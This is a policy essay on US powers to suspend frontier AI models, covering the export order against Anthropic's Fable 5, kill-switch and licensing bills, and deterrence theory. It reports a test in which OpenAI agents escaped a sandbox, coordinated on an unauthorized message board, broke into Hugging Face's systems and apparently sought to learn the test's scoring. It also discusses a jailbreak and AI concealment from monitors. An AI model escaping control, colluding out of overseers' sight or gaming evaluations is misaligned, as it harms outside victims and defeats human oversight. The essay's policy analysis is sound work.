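The Commerce Department could have put the models on its public control list. The Biden administration had planned a rule adding a category for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category that BIS keeps for new technologies, which would let BIS publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would deter developers better than a private letter, because they could see in advance which models were at risk.

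The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president wide powers over transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to forbid certain cloud services to Russia, so remote access is less of an obstacle than under the export rules. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A 2019 executive order under the same act covers foreign threats to American information technology, but it fits badly because its drafters had imports in mind. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also names the arms export rules as a possible basis, though using them would presumably require treating a consumer product as a military one.

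Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had used another power against Anthropic by naming it a supply-chain risk. That label threatens a company's defence business, whereas an export order can take its product away from the public. Developers can challenge the use of any of these laws in court, but a developer with 90 minutes to comply can't wait for a ruling, and Anthropic obeyed the order even though it disagreed with it.

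### How the models came back

Soon after the order, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. In the letter, he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols for releases, but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

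Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. How much this improved safety depends on who was right about the flaw. If weaker models could already do everything Amazon had demonstrated, the classifier did little to hinder attackers while making the product more obstructive for users.

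On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Baran also reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

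Anthropic published its own, fuller list of promises. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly share information on serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, but the last two weeks of June still produced commitments about future models that went well beyond repairing one flaw.

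The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's account and high by Sacks's. If both sides had accepted such a scale beforehand, they could have argued about the finding's score, and a regulator could have set a score that would trigger an order.

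### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the administration's main policy on frontier models, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order sets up a voluntary review in which the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. Under the order, "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a requirement for licences or prior clearance.

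Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the June suspension a stark contradiction of that sentence. The legal conflict is smaller, because the sentence prevents officials from citing that section as their authority but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Still, a developer who read the sentence in early June would have had good reason to think that no official was about to demand a licence.

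Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who may see it among the things outsiders did not know. The framework also may not be voluntary in practice. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. A congressman later asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to skip the executive order's process now knew this.

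On 29 September, Trump and six heads or senior executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks: internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no provision for stopping a model. It also has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

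Three weeks later, a senior official described something closer to policing by the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and handles its relations with developers. In an interview reported by Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited June as proof that the government would act, saying that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

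### Deterrence without a known rule

Anthropic's conduct before 12 June provides almost no evidence either way on whether the threat of suspension deters developers. The company could have been deterred only if it thought an order was possible and had some idea of what would trigger one. But officials had never used export controls in this way, the president had just disclaimed licensing, and the department had reportedly cleared the model. A reasonable estimate of q, the chance that the authority acts, would therefore have been close to zero.

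Developers learned from the suspension that officials were willing to cut off, in an afternoon, a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That should raise their estimates of q. But the government retreated in under three weeks, and a developer that expects a short stop will estimate a lower S, the cost of the stop. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says several outlets attributed the retreat partly to criticism from industry and fear of foreign competition, though officials did not confirm this.

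It is less clear what the threat is meant to prevent. Kessler and Michael both tied it to cooperation with the government. Fear of an export order might therefore make developers more willing to grant officials early access or delay a launch when asked, and some of those requests will be sensible. But a cooperative company can still be careless. If it quietly dropped a promised safeguard while staying on good terms with the government, it would have little to fear from this kind of threat. A careful developer might have much more to fear if it disputed an official's technical judgement.

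The order's effect on rivals depends on why they think it was issued. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, linked the order to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Rivals who conclude that the order was about Anthropic have little reason to change their behaviour. Those who conclude that it could happen to any developer may not be deterred either, because good conduct would give them little protection. Suppose they put the chance of a stop at 0.6 for a developer caught misbehaving and 0.5 for a careful developer that officials examine. With the earlier figures for detection (0.3) and cost ($1 billion), behaving well is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $30 million. It was worth $240 million when the chance was 0.8 for a developer caught misbehaving and zero for a careful one.

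R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that an export order used once in this way becomes a standing tool for this administration and later ones. That may be true in practice, and Michael's remarks in October support it. But a standing legal power also has written conditions for its use. The Atlantic Council wants the department to publish such conditions, including how to distinguish a flaw that a developer can patch from a national-security emergency. Until it does, the surest way for a developer to avoid an order is to agree to whatever officials ask.

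## Emergency powers proposed in the United States

In February 2024, about two years before the order to Anthropic, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes it as the first state or national bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models. This requirement covered only training runs and copies under the developer's own control, not weights that others had already downloaded. It also required developers only to have the capability, so an official who wanted a model shut down would still have had to ask a court.

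Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Critics had objected to many provisions besides the shutdown duty, including new liability for developers whose models caused "critical harms". The main frontier AI bills of 2025, in California, New York and Michigan, focused on transparency instead. In July 2026, a proposal in Congress revived the shutdown duty and added a power for the government to order a shutdown.

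### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. During an internal test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's live systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call, quotes OpenAI as saying that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so OpenAI had asked the models to hack, though not to attack a real company.

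According to early reports, the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites both the break-in and the June order, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The break-in drew attention to the bill, but the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This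 earlier drafting may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the Director of National Intelligence would only have a right to be consulted.

The bill applies only to companies that operate a covered technology or a system built on one, offer it to others through an API or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices.

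These tests do not cover a laboratory that keeps a very capable model for its own use, and probably do not cover one that only publishes weights. The revenue test is also hard to apply to a new model, which earned nothing last year. The sensible reading is that revenue from any covered technology counts, but the text refers to "such technology", and a developer could argue that this means only the model in question. The Secretary could close some of these gaps when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

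Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop inference (the running of a model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might slow a model, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version before shutting anything down. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

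The emergency power itself depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
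- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires harm, and the fourth is the broadest. The bill gives examples, such as a system that alters its safety restrictions or accesses its own weights without permission, but the list is open-ended. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding agent that started rewriting the wrong program.

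The remedy limits this breadth. Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

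Because the bill says "has occurred", a forecast of danger would not be enough. The June order would probably have failed this test, since Amazon's researchers had shown that a person could get round Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported the model pursuing goals of its own. The sponsors present their bill as an answer to that episode, but its procedure would apply to a different kind of case. The bill also does not limit export-control law, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

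A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. The court could presumably pause an order under its ordinary powers, but the bill gives it no deadline. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding and no date on which an order lapses, so a mistaken order could last a long time.

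The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to report an incident within 15 days, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must hold a hearing and consider the company's culpability, its past violations and whether it disclosed the violation itself. A minor breach or technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days. Even the higher penalty is small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. But the Secretary can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the order, so a company could not safely pay the penalty and carry on, as it might under the EU's Article 93.

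### The other proposals

Three more federal proposals had been put forward by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The July version would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Training compute is easier to check than a model's abilities, but a developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model below the threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have 72 hours to report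 an incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident would have to be reported even if they caused no harm.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, an under secretary, without Senate confirmation, so the official would depend on the Secretary for the job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* attributes this arrangement to a quirk of naming, since an earlier draft gave the same work to an agency director.

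Trahan has since reworked the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The bill still contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its main power would therefore apply earlier than a stop order. Officials who doubt a model could withhold approval before anyone depends on it, and the developer would have to make the case for release.

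The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the US proposals. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

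Most of the proposed legislation would take 18 months to start, but the power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this power as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the testing meant to help it decide when to do so.

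California returned to the subject on 16 November, the day it sued OpenAI over the break-in, when Newsom's administration published a report called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency, the proposed power would let state officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe, or that there was a serious risk of people losing control of it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after each order. The legislature would have to pass a law before any of this took effect.

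Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other department could suspend a model. Four months earlier, Anthropic had lost two models because of a letter from one official, so its preference for a judge is understandable. Requiring a judge would also make a suspension slower and less likely, which would benefit any developer.

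The table compares the six proposals. Dashes mark points that the summaries named above do not settle.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | Trigger | Standard of proof | Duration | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None stated | No limit stated | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day for violating the order provisions |
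| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce Department regulator | A dangerous model | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | No approval for release | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | — | — | — | Civil penalties |
| California report | State officials | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of control | Compelling evidence | Until the imminent danger has passed | Court review; the order applies meanwhile unless a court blocks it | — |
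| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties, from listed causes | — | — | — | — |

None of the six is law. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected as their caucus chair, wants a vote on it before this Congress ends on 3 January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

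President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. In September he said that existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Since June, those authorities have evidently included export controls, which were created for another purpose and have few written conditions on their use. With that power already available, he has little reason to sign a bill that requires hearings and allows appeals.

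### Testing the triggers on the July break-in

If the Kill Switch Act had been in force when the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered company. The escape looks like a loss-of-control scenario, but the other kinds of incident fit less well. Nobody has reported deaths, damage near $100 million or resistance to a shutdown instruction, and the message board would count as concealment only if the agents used it to avoid monitoring.

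The bill's examples of lost control mostly concern methods, such as altering safety restrictions or subverting a monitor. They would weaken a reply OpenAI could make, that it had given the agents their goal of doing well on a hacking test and only their methods were unintended.

The main difficulty is the bill's requirement that a covered incident happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). If anything that results from a test counts as part of the test, an order would have been unlawful. Tom's Hardware reads the bill this way and concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power, while Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open.

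The government would have argued that the exclusion covers what the agents did inside the test environment, but not the break-in. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's best argument would have relied on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Red-teaming already means structured testing in a controlled environment, so "other" testing presumably includes tests without one. A badly contained test might therefore still count as structured testing, regardless of where its agents end up.

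The government's reading better fits the purpose of the exclusion. Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour where it can't hurt anyone, and that reason does not apply once the agents are inside another company's systems. An order would therefore have been defensible, but at serious risk of being overturned. The D.C. Circuit would have decided the question after the order was issued, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

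Even a lawful order would have had to be proportionate. The Secretary could have made OpenAI halt the test and cut the agents off. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers because of what it did when prompted to hack would have been much harder to justify. The bill might not have covered the unreleased model, because it applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others and OpenAI was not yet offering that model to anyone.

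The exclusion also weakens the reporting duty, which uses the same definition of an incident. On OpenAI's reading, the bill would not have required it to tell the Secretary about the break-in. This may be the more serious flaw for deterrence, since a threat to act on incidents is weak if developers can lawfully keep them secret. The sponsors could fix both problems by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment.

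The other proposals fare differently:

- **MONITOR Act:** A requirement for approval before release would not have caught a model that OpenAI was still testing.
- **SAFE AI Act:** The emergency power could have applied while the attack was under way, if officials had known of it. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes the harm to Hugging Face closely.
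- **California report:** Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company would be good evidence of a serious risk of loss of control. The least restrictive measure would again have been to end the test.
- **Anthropic's draft:** The break-in involved both a cyberattack and a model evading controls, but the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion. A judge would have needed evidence that something far worse was imminent.

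The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents that have done no harm suits a case like this one, but whether its blocking power would apply depends on how the revised text treats models in internal use.

### Danger and fault

None of the emergency triggers requires the developer to be at fault. Officials or a judge could stop a model under the Kill Switch Act, the SAFE AI draft, the California report or Anthropic's draft even if its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Interference with a shutdown instruction is the trigger that comes closest to misconduct, because the developer might be the one interfering, but the definition also covers interference by the system.

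Other provisions do depend on fault. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could be fined for lacking a shutdown capability, hiding an incident or defying an order. Releasing a model without approval would presumably breach the MONITOR Act. The clearest fault test was in the Senate talks that Reuters reported in September. Negotiators discussed a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

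A danger trigger suits an emergency because officials can act before settling who was to blame. In July it was obvious that agents were attacking a real company, and investigators could determine later whether OpenAI had been negligent in isolating them.

A danger trigger can also deter, but only to the extent that care prevents incidents. Let r be the chance of an incident if the developer is careless and s the chance if it is careful. With b, q and S as before, the threat makes carelessness unprofitable when

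b < (r − s) × q × S

In this example, the developer gains the earlier $200 million by skipping precautions, a stop costs it $1 billion, and the authority has a 0.8 chance of acting after an incident. If precautions cut the chance of an incident from 0.3 to 0.2, they reduce the expected cost of a stop by only $80 million, so the developer skips them. If they cut it from 0.3 to 0.02, the reduction is $224 million and the developer takes them. At these figures, the threat of a stop deters carelessness only if precautions lower the chance of an incident by at least 25 percentage points.

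This is plausible for some precautions. Agents with no physical connection to the internet can't easily break into anyone's servers, so a developer that fears a stop has good reason to cut the connection before a hacking test. It is less plausible for a model that passes every test its developer knew how to run and then pursues a goal nobody intended. Only the fines can deter misconduct that never produces an incident, such as quietly dropping a promised safeguard, because it would not set off a danger trigger.

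## The case that a standing power deters misconduct

A stop power could deter misconduct even if officials almost never used it. The idea comes from responsive regulation, a theory that law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book. They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only when a company won't cooperate. The mild measures work because the company knows that refusing could lead to the harshest one.

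### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that companies have mixed motives for obeying the law. Some obey only when it is profitable, but most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may think either way on different occasions. Companies motivated by money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that mostly punishes wastes its budget on litigation, loses the goodwill of people who meant to comply, and encourages the industry to look for loopholes.

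Braithwaite therefore recommends escalating sanctions, which he draws as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. In his example, officials first try persuasion, then a warning letter, a civil penalty and a criminal penalty. If these fail, they suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar policy by assuming instead that companies care only about cost. He found that the best strategy is often tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

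The power to withdraw a model can deter misconduct even if it is rarely used. Suppose an authority asks a developer to add a safeguard that costs $100 million. If the only penalty for refusing is an expected fine of $50 million, the developer will refuse. If the authority can also withdraw the model, which would cost the developer $1 billion, the developer will add the safeguard if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above 5 per cent, and the authority won't have to use either sanction. The fine is still useful, because without it a developer could refuse until just before the withdrawal and then comply at no extra cost.

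The original evidence for the theory is thin. Braithwaite and colleagues classified 96 Australian regulators and found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. The central bank could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could halt production at huge cost. Braithwaite calls these agencies "Benign Big Guns", but he could not tell from the data whether they achieved more than other agencies, and he presents the idea as tentative. Banks and oil companies are also few and deal with the same officials for years, which may make them easier to persuade whatever the sanction, and the same could be true of frontier developers.

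John Braithwaite's website lists later studies as evidence that the approach works. But *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the "benign big gun" as a general theory, partly because nonviolent resistance to governments has succeeded twice as often as armed struggle. This evidence is only loosely relevant to AI, since switching off a server is not violence, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher final sanction always helps.

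### The pyramid in AI law

The EU has the fullest set of steps for general-purpose models.

| Step in Braithwaite's example | Closest EU equivalent |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Technical compliance dialogue |
| Warning letter | Formal request for information, or preliminary findings |
| Civil penalty | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
| Criminal penalty | None |
| Suspension of licence | Restriction of the model |
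| Revocation of licence | Withdrawal or recall |

The match is weakest for the gravest sanction, which depends on a milder one, the fine. China's rules for AI services are closer to tit-for-tat, since a correction order comes before most suspensions.

In June 2026 the United States could use persuasion or an export order, but had few options between the two. The AI Kill Switch Act would add fines, but it mostly keeps them separate from the power to stop a model. Repeated violations of the reporting rules would not bring a company closer to a shutdown, because a shutdown order requires a covered incident.

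### Why a stop might deter better than a fine or a lawsuit

A stop can cost a rich company more than most fines. The EU's maximum fine is three per cent of annual turnover. A developer would lose that much revenue in about eleven days if a stop ended all its sales, and in about 22 days if it ended half of them. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the developer's older models, and larger if they switched to a rival and stayed.

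A stop also takes effect much sooner than liability. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in almost four months after the company disclosed it, and a judgment could take years. For a developer that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year, paying $1 billion in five years is equivalent to paying about $400 million today. The manager responsible may also have left by then. But officials who decide quickly are more likely to stop a developer that did nothing wrong, and such mistakes weaken deterrence.

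The threat of a stop may also help safety staff inside the company. During his fieldwork, Braithwaite saw safety directors at coal mines take inspectors aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and show them the files. A nursing home administrator said that without inspections the staff would have no power over the owner. A safety team at an AI developer could similarly argue that delaying a launch costs less than having a deployed system stopped. This would partly offset a manager's incentive to take credit for an early release and leave the company to bear the cost of a stop. But inspectors visited the mines and nursing homes in person, so staff had someone to tell. AI regulators would need similar access, or protected ways for employees to report.

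Finally, a written rule shows developers what to avoid. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* similarly treats the government's improvisation as evidence that companies and allies need a more stable system. Clear standards help deter misconduct by widening the gap between a careless developer's risk of having a model suspended or withdrawn and a careful developer's risk.

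Precise rules also create loopholes, such as the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for "structured testing". Braithwaite expects regulators to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

### What supporters say

Dario Amodei called for a stop power on 10 June 2026, two days before the government suspended his company's models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Anthropic had previously favoured transparency laws because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. His comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo independent tests for four risks:

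- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit the power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Amodei uses the word "deter" about the release of dangerous models. The power could encourage care, because a developer that expected its model to fail might well add safeguards or hold it back. But it would also apply to a careful developer whose model turned out to be dangerous anyway. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. Mandatory tests would be easier for a large developer to afford, although a power to withdraw models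 would also threaten Anthropic's own business.

Backers of the Kill Switch Act mostly talk about control. In a press release from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu says the government needs clear authority to shut down "rogue AI models", and Moran says people must remain able to control what they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that "[b]rakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. The release also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. These statements include no prediction that developers will break fewer rules because they fear an order.

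California's panel consisted of Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the scholars Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Newsom asked them to explore how to shut down dangerous models before they caused more harm, which is containment. But the power they recommended resembles an enforcement pyramid because, according to CalMatters, it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

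The clearest official claims of deterrence came from Kessler and Michael, who were defending the use of export controls and wanted developers to cooperate with the government. Supporters of a standing power mostly promise containment, so the case that it would deter misconduct depends largely on regulatory theory.

### What the argument needs

The authority has to learn of misconduct before it can threaten to act on it. California's panel would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It would also license outside auditors and consider letting officials assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers they hope to work with again.

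Developers also have to believe the threat. Braithwaite warns that a regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can rarely use it, because the public and politicians would accept it only for an extraordinary offence. A developer that knows its regulator has only such a drastic sanction can ignore milder requests. The threat is also weaker if the company can relocate. Wiblin, who supports California's proposal, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that frontier developers couldn't move all their researchers within months.

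The trigger should depend on something the developer controls, such as whether it refuses to fix a known fault. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that California's power would also apply when a company is unable to act, which could include an honest accident. The panel would reduce this problem by requiring developers to show in advance that they can shut their models down. A developer that neglected to prepare would then be at fault for being unable to respond.

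A developer whose system is suspended also needs a way to get the suspension lifted, or it has little reason to fix the fault. But making this easy weakens the deterrent. Suppose a suspension costs the developer $50 million a day and misconduct has a 24% chance of leading to one. A 20-day suspension then has an expected cost of $240 million, enough to deter a breach worth $200 million. If a quick fix ends the suspension after ten days, the expected cost falls to $120 million and the developer goes ahead with the breach. The authority could solve this by lifting the suspension once the developer has fixed the fault, but still fining it for the original breach.

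Tit-for-tat also assumes the company and the regulator expect to keep dealing with each other. This assumption is usually reasonable because frontier developers release new models often. It would fail if a developer believed one release would put it permanently ahead of its rivals, because the developer would care much less about how officials treated its next model.

### Keeping a heavier sanction in reserve

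A power with only one kind of stop provides no marginal deterrence. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. Freakonomics traces the idea to the eighteenth-century criminologist Cesare Beccaria and to Thomas More, who wrote in 1516 that it was absurd and dangerous to punish theft and murder the same way.

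Suppose a developer under pressure from rivals has decided to skip at least some of the safety tests it promised. Skipping some would gain it $350 million, and skipping all would gain it $400 million. If either breach carries a 24% chance of a stop that costs the developer $1 billion, the expected sanction is $240 million in both cases, so the developer does better by skipping every test. Now suppose that skipping only some tests carries the same chance of a lesser sanction, a restriction that costs $400 million. The expected sanction for that breach falls to $96 million. The developer would then come out $254 million ahead by skipping some tests and $160 million ahead by skipping all of them, so it skips only some.

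Supporters of a stop power can therefore reply that officials should also have milder measures, such as the slowdowns and moves to an older version listed in the Kill Switch Act. Some of these measures are clearly practical, since Anthropic already passes a request to an older model when Fable 5 blocks it. Milder measures are also easier for officials to justify, so threats to use them are more believable.

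Graduated stops also have a drawback, because a smaller sanction deters less. In the same example, a developer that would gain $150 million from skipping some of the tests would be deterred by an expected sanction of $240 million, but not by one of $96 million. Stigler notes that the state pursues serious offenders harder, so the chance of punishment rises with the offence even when the penalty is fixed. An authority with only one kind of stop might therefore still deter the worst misconduct, but developers would expect to get away with minor breaches.

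Partial measures work best when the fault is confined to one function. If a model has learned to deceive the systems that monitor it, disabling its coding tools doesn't remove the problem. In an emergency, officials may also have to start with a full shutdown because they have no time to try milder steps. To keep the deterrent effect, the law would have to separate an emergency stop, which ends when the danger does, from the penalties for any misconduct that led to it.

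## The case that stop orders contain harm but deter little

A government could want the power to stop a model so that it can contain harm, yet expect the threat of a stop order to deter little misconduct and rely on other measures for that. Perez explains why AI systems will need stopping however well developers behave. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), argues that the prospect of paying damages should be developers' main incentive to behave well. The claim that stop orders deter little doesn't follow from either argument, so it needs separate support.

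### Failure as a normal event

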